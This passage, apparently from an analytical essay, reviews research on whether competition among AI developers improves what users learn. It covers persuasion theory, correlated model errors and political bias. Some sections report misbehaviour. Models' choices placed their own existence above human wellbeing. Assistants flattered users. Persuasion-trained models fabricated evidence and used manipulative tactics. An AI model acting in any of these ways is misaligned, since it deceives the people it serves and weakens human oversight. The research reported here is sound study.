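If each company could also test the other's drug, each would want to expose its competitor, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica call the general condition "Blackwell-connected". It holds if each sender, whatever the others reveal, can add enough information alone to produce any more informative outcome that the senders could produce together. They prove that collusion never reveals more than competition when this condition holds, whatever the senders want, but that it reveals more under some preferences when the condition fails.

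The proof supposes that the senders would reveal more by colluding than they do in equilibrium. At least one of them must then prefer the more informative outcome. Under the condition, that sender can bring it about alone, and so would already have done so.

Here, one outcome counts as "more" informative than another only if it would help every possible listener at least as much. Competition could still reveal different facts than collusion would, and those facts could be less useful.

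Whether an AI system can supply the facts a rival leaves out probably depends on the subject. If the governor's prisoners appear in public court records, any developer's system could list them. But only the developer has the records of how its system was trained or what the system told other users, so a competitor cannot fill in what that developer omits. Researchers can partly make up for this by questioning a rival's chatbot.

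Gentzkow and Kamenica also give an example in which two media firms can publish a story immediately or check it first. Checking makes the story more accurate, but it also shows how good a firm's reporters are, because good reporters finish sooner. Only one firm in four has good reporters, so checking usually makes a firm look bad. If both firms care little about informing the public, both rush to publish. If they could agree on a policy, both would check, as long as at least one of them cared at all about informing the public.

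### What happened in the laboratory

These results assume that everyone reasons perfectly. Wu and Ye (2021) tested a version of the trial on people in *Competition in Persuasion*, which has the same title as the earlier theory paper.

A box held three red balls and seven blue ones, and a computer drew one. In the first treatment, one sender earned 100 if the receiver guessed red, and the receiver earned 50 for a correct guess. Neither of them saw the ball. The sender chose one of three detectors: one that always showed the true colour, one that showed nothing, and a noisy one that showed red every time the ball was red and one time in five when it was blue. The receiver saw which detector the sender had chosen and what it showed.

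The noisy detector shows red 44 percent of the time, and when it does, there is a 68 percent chance that the ball is red. A sensible receiver therefore guesses red, and the sender wins 44 times in 100 instead of 30 with the accurate detector. Most people played this way, with senders strongly preferring the noisy detector and receivers following its signal.

The second treatment added a sender who won if the receiver guessed blue. He moved after seeing what the first sender's detector had shown, and chose from similar detectors, except that his noisy one erred towards blue. If everyone plays perfectly and the first sender uses his noisy detector, the second sender replies with his own, which shows blue for every blue ball and for one red ball in five. The receiver guesses red only when both detectors show red, so the first sender wins only 24 times in 100. He would do better with the accurate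 detector, so the theory predicts that the receiver learns the truth.

With a second sender, receivers got significantly more information and earned more than they had with one. But they still got much less than the full truth, and the first sender still favoured the noisy detector. Most of the improvement came from what the second sender added rather than from greater honesty by the first.

Wu and Ye attribute this to small mistakes. Second senders did not always choose the best reply, and receivers did not always follow it when they should have. These mistakes made the punishment unreliable, and first senders earned as much from the noisy detector as from the accurate one. The experiment supports the idea that an opposed persuader gives listeners better information, but not the prediction that it makes the other persuaders honest. This could matter a great deal for AI systems, since a system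 that misleads its users will lose little if few of them notice when a competitor contradicts it.

The senders in that experiment could not lie, but those in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) could. Two senders saw a number between −100 and 100, and a decision-maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One sender always wanted her to guess positive, and the other always wanted her to guess negative. A sender could report any number but paid more the further it was from the truth. Only one sender reported in one treatment, and both did in the other. Groups of three played 30 rounds.

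Decision-makers did no better with two senders than with one. Each sender spent about as much on lying as a single sender did, so total spending on lies roughly doubled, but each lie succeeded less often. Participants as a group ended up worse off. Both treatments had an equilibrium in which decision-makers would have learned everything they needed, but in practice they were sometimes too trusting and sometimes too suspicious.

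Other experiments that Albertazzi and colleagues review have mixed results. In two, adding a second expert did not improve decisions when the experts disagreed along a single dimension. In another, more information reached the decision-maker when there were several dimensions. In a 2023 experiment by Agranov and colleagues, sellers who knew the quality of their own products competed for customers. Competition made the sellers lie more often and the buyers more credulous. AI developers resemble those sellers at least as much as they resemble lawyers, because they compete to sell a product rather than to win an argument about one shared question.

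### Can differently flawed AI systems add up to a good one?

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) apply the theory of persuasion directly to AI. They ask whether a user could do as well with several AI systems whose goals each differ from hers as with one perfectly aligned system, meaning one with exactly her goals.

The user, Alice, has to choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts that the AI systems know more about than she does. Her utility measures how good each action is for her, given the facts. Each developer has its own utility, which also depends on what Alice does. The developers first commit to rules for how their systems converse, much as a company fixes a model's weights and releases it. Alice then learns these rules, talks to the systems, updates her beliefs and acts.

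The main example is a doctor who gets advice from AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system's objective includes the patient's recovery but also prescriptions of its sponsor's drug, so none fully matches the doctor's. But if every relevant company has a system, averaging their objectives cancels out the commercial biases, because each prescription benefits exactly one company, and the average matches the doctor's objective.

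They require Alice's utility to be close to some weighted average of the developers' utilities. In geometry, the set of all such averages is the convex hull. There must be weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative, and a constant c, such that for every action a and every state of the facts y,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε,

where U₁ to U_k are the developers' utilities, u is Alice's, and ε is the largest error allowed. Nobody has to know the weights or calculate the average.

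In the main theorem, Alice's expected utility in every equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned system would give her. If one developer replaced its system with the perfectly aligned one, Alice could ignore all the others, so she would do at least as well as with that system alone. In equilibrium no developer gains by making this switch, so the weighted sum of the developers' utilities does not rise either. This sum is within ε of Alice's utility both before and after the switch, so she cannot gain more than 2ε from it.

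The argument requires the switch to have the same effect whichever developer makes it. This is true if a perfectly aligned system could lead Alice to her best action, since she would then take that action no matter whose system told her about it.

Two further theorems relax this requirement. In one, Alice reports her beliefs honestly and chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but not always the best. She still does nearly as well as she would with full information if her information and the systems' information largely overlap. In the other, she tries all the systems and then uses only the one that is best for her. The same limit of 2ε applies, with no other assumption about what she or the systems know.

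Variety among persuaders is not enough for the theorem to help the judge; they also have to respond to each other. Collina and colleagues construct another trial, in which two-thirds of defendants are guilty and the judge's utility is exactly the sum of a prosecutor's and a defence lawyer's, so ε is zero. But each lawyer acts as though the other did not exist. The prosecutor presents nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defence lawyer designs a test that clears all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones. After hearing both lawyers, the judge is right two times in three, the same as if she had convicted everyone without a trial.

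### How good is the evidence for the condition?

The condition could come about by accident. If every developer tried to build what Alice wants and each missed at random, the average of enough systems' utilities would be close to hers. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many systems would be enough. With ten possible actions, ten possible states, an error of at most 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the result is 415. Fewer might do, since the formula is conservative, but there are only a handful of leading developers. The formula also assumes that the systems' errors are independent, and systems trained on similar text may well share errors.

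The experiments are more encouraging, though simple. In one, the researchers asked a language model to rate 1,000 ethical scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated its ratings as Alice's utility. They then rephrased the instructions in 100 ways to create 100 imperfect imitations. The best weighted combination had an average squared error 52 percent lower than the best single imitation. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was 75 percent. An unweighted average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single imitation.

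The ethics test is weak evidence about rival developers because Alice and all her imitators were the same model with different instructions. A more relevant test compared nine language models' answers to American opinion surveys with individual people's answers. Combinations of models usually matched a person's answers better than any single model did.

All of these tests measure average error, but the condition as stated must hold for every action and every state. If a combination is wrong by 0.5 on one question in a hundred and perfect on the rest, its average squared error is only 0.0025. That one question could be whether the governor may jail people without trial. The proof requires somewhat less than the full condition, because only outcomes that could occur in equilibrium or with an ideal system matter. But the guarantee is an average over all the times Alice asks for advice. She could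 get excellent advice about her health for years and be misled once, about an emergency decree, and the theorem would still hold unless that occasion counted for a lot in her utility.

They also calculated equilibria for small artificial markets of up to six systems. Alice always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and often better. In most cases, going from one system to two helped her significantly. The calculations used invented or simplified preferences and involved no real AI systems.

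### When no system values what the user values

A small example shows what kind of disagreement the theorem needs. Suppose that Alice's actions matter in two ways. The first is how far they favour the left over the right, which we can call x and measure from −1 to 1. The second is how well they preserve people's ability to refuse AI advice, for instance by keeping doctors and officials who can decide without it. Call this z and measure it from 0 to 1. Alice cares only about z. One AI system favours the left, the other favours the right, and both care only a little about refusal:

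- left system: x + 0.2z
- right system: −x + 0.2z
- Alice: z

Collina and colleagues point out that the weights can add up to any amount. Multiplying each system's utility by 2.5 and adding the results gives exactly z, Alice's interest, so the error is zero and she gets all that she wants under competition. If the weights had to add up to one, as in the plain average of 0.2z, the error could not be smaller than 0.4, and the theorem would guarantee her almost nothing.

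Suppose the available advice leaves z at one half, and either developer could switch to a perfectly aligned system that raises it to 1. The switch might also move politics to the left or the right, but whatever one system loses from that, the other gains. Both also gain 0.1 because the higher z protects refusal better. At least one system therefore gains overall, and its developer will make the switch.

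Every system can undervalue refusal without harm, as long as each values it a little and they disagree about everything else, but this can fail in several ways.

If neither system's utility depends on refusal, their utilities are x and −x, and no combination of these contains z. The smallest possible error is 0.5, and the theorem guarantees Alice a utility of at least zero, which she would have anyway. The result is the same if both systems would prefer people to be unable to refuse.

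It also fails if the systems share another aim. Let t, also from 0 to 1, be how much people rely on AI products, and suppose both systems value it fully while Alice does not care about it. Their utilities become x + 0.2z + t and −x + 0.2z + t. The weights that recovered Alice's utility now produce z + 5t. No system dislikes t, so nothing cancels it, and if t and z can vary freely the smallest error is again 0.5. Adding a hundred systems from across the political spectrum would not help if they all valued t in this way. This is probably the most realistic of the failures, because every developer earns more when people rely more on its product.

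If the condition fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but Alice won't necessarily suffer. Competition might still help her somewhat, or a law might protect people's right to refuse.

### Many users, and systems that know who they are

Real systems have many users who want different things. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to this case in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* and compare two kinds of market. In the personalised market, a developer's system can behave differently for each user, as chatbots with accounts and memories can. In the anonymous market, a developer offers everyone the same system, as with models that anyone can download.

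In one model, each developer's utility is split into parts, one for each user, and each user's own utility is assumed to be close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her. With personalised systems, every user then does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned system that knows what all the developers know. With anonymous systems, there can be equilibria in which nobody learns anything useful, because a developer that dislikes what some users would do with a fact may withhold it from everyone.

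Anonymous systems can also serve everyone well, but under stricter assumptions. Roughly, what the developers want must be a combination of what their users want. In a test on opinion surveys, with demographic groups as the users, the errors for this stricter condition were about 40 percent larger. Anonymous markets are also more fragile, because one new user with unusual preferences can break the guarantee for the others. This cannot happen in the personalised market.

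This result favours personalisation, which is surprising because people often fear it as a tool of manipulation. But the result depends on competition. As Collina and colleagues note, earlier research found that a single sender who can speak privately to each receiver can exploit each of them separately. Personalisation would therefore be most dangerous if one owner or government controlled all the systems.

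The model also leaves out what the schoolteacher would gain from visible disagreement. It assumes that a developer's interest in her is separate from its interest in her neighbours, and that her own utility depends only on the facts and her own actions. But a governor who wants to stay in power cares whether enough people obey at the same time, and the teacher has to consider whether others will speak up with her.

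### Assumptions that may not hold in practice

The listener in these models reasons perfectly, or almost perfectly. Extra information never overwhelms her, so no sender can bury a rival's evidence under useless messages. She also knows what she wants, and no persuader can change it. A real persuader may not need to hide the facts about the jailings if he can convince people not to mind the jailings.

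She also knows how each sender chooses what to tell her, and no sender can change his method afterwards. AI developers fix a model's weights before release, but they can change its instructions overnight, and users may not notice. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that systems which remember and adapt may need a different theory, one that doesn't assume senders commit to a method.

In most of the models, Alice hears every sender. The theorem about choosing a single system seems to avoid this assumption, but Alice must first find out how useful each system would be to her. She can easily test whether an assistant writes good letters, but testing whether it would tell her the truth about an emergency decree is much harder, because she would need to know the truth already.

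Finally, an equilibrium only rules out gains that one sender could make alone, so developers could still agree to keep a shared secret. If the senders choose one after another, they may not even need an agreement. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that each sender may then keep quiet about something he would like to reveal, because he expects the others to respond with revelations that would leave him worse off. Two developers that each know of a serious fault in the other's system could both stay silent for this reason.

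## How alike are AI systems from different developers, and why?

A second AI system can expose a mistake by the first only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Researchers have mostly tested whether systems share mistakes by using exam questions, forecasts and small writing tasks, which are easier to score than advice about whether to obey a governor. The results are still relevant to such advice, because whatever makes two systems share a mistake about chemistry might also make them share one about an emergency decree.

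### When two systems are both wrong

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers that several hundred models gave to multiple-choice questions. The data came from two public leaderboards: Helm, where 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, and one run by the company HuggingFace, where 349 models had answered 12,032. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong.

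When two models both got a Helm question wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so models that erred at random would have matched a third of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average pair matched on 42 percent of the questions both models got wrong, compared with 13 percent by chance.

Accurate models made the most similar errors. Kim and colleagues estimate that two Helm models that are each one standard deviation better than average would give the same wrong answer on about 74 percent of the questions they both get wrong. Sharing a developer raises that agreement by only about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. Someone who switches from one leading assistant to a competitor's may therefore avoid fewer errors than she expects. Some of this agreement could be harmless,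 because answer keys contain mistakes and good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

Kim and colleagues also simulated the job market that Bommasani, Creel and colleagues had worried about. Twenty firms each picked a model at random to rank the same applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. About 20 percent of the applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the rejections were errors.

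Polling several models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. In a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but 15 people guessing among four options would do about as well. A lone right answer also helps a user only if she has a reason to believe it over the others.

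### Hard questions and tempting answers

Two students who have never met may fail the same exam questions because those questions are hard. Suppose that half the questions are easy and each student gets 90 percent of them right, while the other half are hard and each gets 10 percent right. Both students will be wrong on 41 percent of the questions, compared with the 25 percent found by multiplying their overall error rates of 50 percent.

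Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect. If three-quarters of the models that miss a Helm question choose the same wrong option, and the rest split evenly between the other two, then two independent models that both miss it will give the same answer 59 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues found almost exactly that rate.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both leaderboards with a standard method from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability and the difficulty of each answer option. Once they allowed for difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Garg had worked on the earlier study and Raghavan had co-written *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, so neither was inclined to dismiss the problem.

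Their method can miss shared failures because it estimates each question's difficulty from how the models themselves perform. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the models' errors seemed hardly correlated, because the method treated any question they all failed as hard. The correlation reappeared as other developers' models were added and got some of those questions right. Similarly, if every AI system had the same blind spot, a comparison among AI systems would record it as a hard question.

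The models on HuggingFace fell into two groups that matched who had built them and what they were built from, rather than what they were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the similarity among these models is real. The HELM models are less varied, and the data are not enough to tell whether they are independent or all alike.

They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of right and wrong answers look like independence. The right baseline therefore depends on the purpose. Someone asking whether a new developer with different methods would help should adjust for question difficulty. A user who checks one assistant against another should use the unadjusted rate, because a tempting wrong answer misleads her just as badly if both systems reached it independently.

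### How many voices do three forecasters make?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) concludes that models from three developers amount to "a single oracle with noise" because their forecasting errors are so similar. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known answers. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and those of Gemini had correlations of about 0.74 and 0.75 with the other two. When Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.78.

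Highly correlated AI systems seem to amount to little more than one voice. The effective number of voices is n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of systems and r is the average correlation between them. With r = 0.78, three systems count as 3/2.56, or about 1.2 voices, and no number of such systems could count as more than 1/0.78, or about 1.3.

But the errors share an ingredient that has nothing to do with AI, which is the outcome. If something happens that everyone thought unlikely, everyone is wrong in the same direction. Suppose that half of all questions turn out as yes, and that two forecasters name probabilities between 0 and 1 completely at random. The outcome contributes a variance of 1/4 to both forecasters' errors, and each one's guesses add a separate variance of 1/12. The correlation between their errors is

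(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

Two random number generators would come close to Spiro's result, and three would count as 1.2 voices even though they have nothing in common.

Random guesses are much less accurate than the models' forecasts, but independent forecasters with some skill can produce results similar to the models'. If three forecasters each give an average of 65 percent to events that happen and 35 percent to events that don't, with a separate random scatter of 20 points around those averages, their errors again have a correlation of 0.75, and they are about as accurate as the three models. Yet a listener who combined their forecasts properly would have three independent sources of evidence. The formula gives 1.2 because it measures how much averaging reduces the error, and averaging can't remove the error that forecasters share when none of them foresaw the outcome.

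Spiro points out that human forecasters' errors usually have correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3, but this range comes from earlier research on other questions. A fairer test would compute the correlation for individual people on the same 568 questions. Another would compare the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not. The three models may well be very alike, but a correlation of 0.78 doesn't show that they are. All three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common fault.

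Other researchers have applied the same formula to tasks where this problem is smaller. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) scored nine AI judges as right or wrong on 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges chose the better of two answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate quantities and measured their errors after adjusting for the shared effect of the true quantity's size.

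| Source | Task | Systems counted | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Forecasts | 3 | 0.78 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Classifying items | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Comparing answers | 10 | about 0.2 | 3.5 | about 5 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Estimating quantities | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

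The effective number varies a good deal with the task, and hard questions could still explain part of these correlations. None of the tasks covered obedience or resistance.

A single correlation can also make systems look fairly independent even if they would fail together on the rare case of serious abuse. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied committees that approve or reject cases, and let the correlation between errors depend on whether a case deserves approval. Using 174,384 votes by 28 models, they estimated the correlations on half of the items and predicted the committees' losses on the other half. The predictions were considerably better than those that assumed independence. In their theory, shared errors leave a minimum error rate that extra voters can't reduce.

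Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus crowd moved towards the models' forecasts. Much of that movement was towards the truth, and after Spiro allowed for this, the remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule one out. The crowd was also far more accurate than any of the models and had little reason to defer to them.

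The crowd's biases before ChatGPT closely resembled the models' biases across five topics. Spiro thinks this suggests that the models learned them from human writing, though five topics provide weak evidence at best.

### Questions without an answer key

Many political questions have no agreed answer, so exam results reveal little about them, but researchers can still compare how varied the answers are. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for answers with similar meanings, and then scored how similar the lists were. Unrelated answers scored 0.1 to 0.2, and identical ones would score 1. Answers from two different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked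 to describe some iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that unrelated answers are the wrong comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and have a similar length and tone even if their ideas differ. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs of answers with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity. An average of 0.71 between two models could therefore mean that they have few ideas in common.

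The objection does not account for all of the excess similarity. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 percent of pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 20 to 32 percent of pairs with different ideas. The models also clearly produce some answers much more often than others. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, about 80 percent of the answers involved a river.

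But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team measured how often people do it now. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of the ones they received.

They also found that rewording the request helps somewhat. When the instructions asked for unexpected images, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, though the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. A user can get some variety by asking for it, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't know there is another view to ask for.

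*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares the sentences that models picked out of 120 web documents with those that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. Two models from 2024 agreed with each other 1.4 times as much as two readers did, and two models from 2026 agreed 4.4 times as much. The models' agreement with readers also grew over that period, but only to the level of agreement between two readers.

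Part of the gap may exist because readers want different things from a page. Still, this is closer to the schoolteacher's problem than metaphors are. If a long official report mentions the jailings in one paragraph, and every assistant picks out the same other paragraphs as important, their users will miss the jailings even though no assistant said anything false.

### Where the likeness comes from

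Developers train their models on much of the same text, and a gap in that text can mislead all the models at once. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show how this works in theory. If one case in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, a random sample of 1,000 cases has a 37 percent chance of containing none from that group. When the group is missing, every model trained on the sample can fail on it, and retraining on the same sample won't help. A sample five times as large reduces the chance of missing the group to less than 1 percent.

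Some errors come from chance events during training, and separate training runs can correct those. Gaps in the training text on political subjects may be deliberate. A government that keeps a subject off the internet keeps it out of the training text of both domestic and foreign developers.

Post-training is the other main suspected cause, because the people who compare answers for different companies may reward similar answers. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) says that post-training is the cause of narrowing that earlier research has identified most consistently. The paper compares base models with their post-trained versions in eight model families and tracks which solutions to climate change each version mentions. This is more informative than an overall variety score, because it matters whether a model has stopped mentioning a minor technology or a major policy.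 Specialising one model in climate questions helped to preserve a broader range of solutions.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied two groups of models whose intermediate versions are public. Answers were already very similar after the first stage of post-training, when a model learns only from examples how to respond to instructions. The later stages, which reward preferred or correct answers, added little to the similarity.

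They then ran that first stage themselves on a base model, using about 1,000 examples. Teaching the model the format "time is a …" was enough to bring out a strong preference for rivers, although no example mentioned time or rivers. Adding one example of the most popular image for a topic raised that image's share to between 48 and 92 percent. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model kept writing about rivers. Base models also showed strong favourites without any post-training when the researchers prompted them suitably.

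So the base model seems to supply the favourites, while post-training brings them out and strengthens them. Fortier and colleagues measured how much each model repeats itself, so we can only infer that this is why different developers' models pick the same favourites. Their results also show how a developer could make its model different, since five to seven copies of the unusual example were enough for the model to adopt the sandwich.

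Shared ancestry can make models extremely similar. On Helm, two Meta models, one of which extends the other's technology to images, gave the same wrong answer on 97 percent of the questions both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.9 percent, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. But a shared family name is a poor guide to shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* detected no extra similarity between models in the same family. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found some in one dataset, but concluded that family, style of instructions and random starting point do not by themselves explain the shared errors.

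Distillation passes on whatever the teacher's text openly expresses, including opinions, and may pass on more. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes subliminal learning, an effect discovered by Cloud and colleagues (2025). They instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes began to name the cat as its favourite animal.

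The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student had the same base model. Hidden traits might therefore spread within a lineage, but a competitor that trained its own base model on another company's outputs would be much less likely to pick them up. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. If that is right, other kinds of training may not transmit such traits even within a lineage.

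Developers often keep the ancestry of their models secret, so a way to compare models using only their outputs would be useful. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes one based on file compression. If a compression program can store two texts together in little more space than one needs alone, the texts share many patterns. Tieman and Markou applied this method to 38 models' answers to open-ended requests, adjusting for similarity that came only from using the same characters. They then checked how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers in ten unrelated tests.

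Pairs of models whose answers had fewer patterns in common also shared fewer errors. The rank correlation between difference in patterns and shared errors was −0.22 after controlling for the models' ability and how similar their answers were in meaning, and it was negative in all ten tests. The score for shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, where zero means no more shared failure than chance.

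When Tieman and Markou sorted the same pairs by how different their answers were in meaning, the score barely changed, from 0.141 to 0.139. So two assistants that give a user different answers on ordinary matters may be just as likely as similar ones to fail together on important ones. The compression test predicts joint failure only modestly and doesn't establish its cause. But even the least similar pairs were above the chance level, which already allows for tempting wrong answers.

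### Do values converge as well?

A system that knows the facts may still steer people according to what it favours. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. From these choices they calculated each model's utility function, the set of outcome scores that best predicts its choices. Larger models chose more consistently. For the largest models, less than 1 percent of the cases checked showed circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

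They also report that the utility functions of more capable models resemble each other more. Nobody seems to have confirmed this independently. The finding that accurate models make similar errors also suggests convergence, but models that make similar errors don't necessarily have similar values.

Part of this convergence also has a simpler explanation. A small model that answers inconsistently can't closely resemble any other model, so similarity would rise with consistency even if the underlying preferences stayed as different as before. Some convergence would be welcome, such as agreement that famine is bad.

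The content of the shared values matters more than the amount of agreement. Mazeika and colleagues found models whose choices placed their own existence above human wellbeing. If all the leading systems had that preference, competition couldn't cancel it out, just as it can't cancel out a shared interest in reliance in Collina and colleagues' theorem. But developers have some control over a model's values. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations outside the training examples.

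### Flattery and fabrication

Flattery is the clearest case of a fault that several developers produced independently. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). All five tended to adapt their answers to the user's views, and often apologised for correct answers when the user questioned them. The researchers also found that, in the human comparisons developers use in post-training, people tended to prefer answers that matched their own views. Those assistants are long out of date, but every developer that rewards what users like still has the same incentive.

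Flattery makes pluralism hard to measure. Two assistants might give opposite answers to a neutral question about the governor's decree, and so appear to disagree. But if a supporter of the governor mentions his opinion first, both may tell him that the decree is reasonable, and if the schoolteacher mentions hers, both may tell her that it is an outrage. People across the town then get conflicting answers, but each person finds that every system she tries agrees with her. Studies that put the same neutral question to every model will miss this.

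Competition may also reward models for making things up. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to persuade and counted the falsehoods they told. They used records of criminal trials in London between 1674 and 1913. The model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and had three turns to convince another model playing a juror. It could lie, unlike the prosecutor in the theory of Bayesian persuasion. Its reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved towards conviction.

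Training made the prosecutors much more convincing. Against a stubborn juror, the smaller of the two main models raised the estimated probability of conviction by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after. Its invented claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. The number of different manipulative or deceptive methods per trial rose by more than a quarter. This behavior carried over to tasks outside the training, in which the models had to sell a house viewing or give nutrition advice.

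Not all of this was lying in the ordinary sense. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether the evidence supported invented claims from the trials. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising fabrications, even though the fabrications became easier to spot. A developer could therefore end up, without anyone intending it, with a system that misleads people and can't reliably identify the false claims when asked.

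The persuaders, the juror and the judge that counted the falsehoods were all Qwen models from one developer, Alibaba. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how the reward affects these models, but weaker evidence that the trained persuaders would convince human listeners or that other developers' models would react in the same way. However, any company that trains a system to sell or to campaign could use a similar reward.

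Two AI systems can share a tendency to fabricate without making the same errors. If one argued for the governor and the other against him, they would invent opposite things. Their users would hear a dispute but could learn less from it than from one honest source, because the teacher could not tell which list of prisoners was real.

Logical argument, an honest method, was also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but misrepresentation and invented evidence were among the methods most strongly associated with them. The best compromise Wei and colleagues found combined instructions about acceptable methods, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonesty. A developer that adopts it may end up with a less persuasive product than a competitor that does not.

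## Do rival AI systems disagree about politics?

In 2026, journalists and researchers asked the leading AI systems political questions, mostly because of elections. Their findings ranged from near agreement among the systems to almost complete opposition, and much of that variation came from how they asked the questions.

### Six systems, thirty words each

In the *Washington Post*'s *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models more than two dozen questions on subjects such as the death penalty, taxes on the wealthy and the electoral college. The questions came from earlier research at Dartmouth and Stanford, and answers were limited to 30 words. A reporter then noted whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The shares below come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge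 Liberal Bias*, and the model versions come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| System | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

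Gab, a right-wing social media site, says it built Arya on conservative principles, yet half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. So a system's advertised politics don't reliably predict its answers. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left on many subjects because xAI trained it on the same data as its competitors, or even on their outputs. That would fit Musk's testimony that xAI had partly used OpenAI's technology.

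Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced", but Gemini nearly always gave both sides, while Grok gave only one side almost three times in four. Which side Grok gave depended on the question. On trans rights it gave only right-leaning arguments, which match Musk's public views, and The Decoder infers that someone had deliberately intervened.

The question closest to domination among those Schaul describes is whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for its resources. Five of the six systems offered no argument for conquest. Gemini did, because it gives both sides of almost everything. Some scholars object that such neutrality tends to help whichever side is already stronger. A balanced answer about the jailings would help the schoolteacher in a town that hears only approval, but it would help the governor if most people had thought the jailings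 indefensible.

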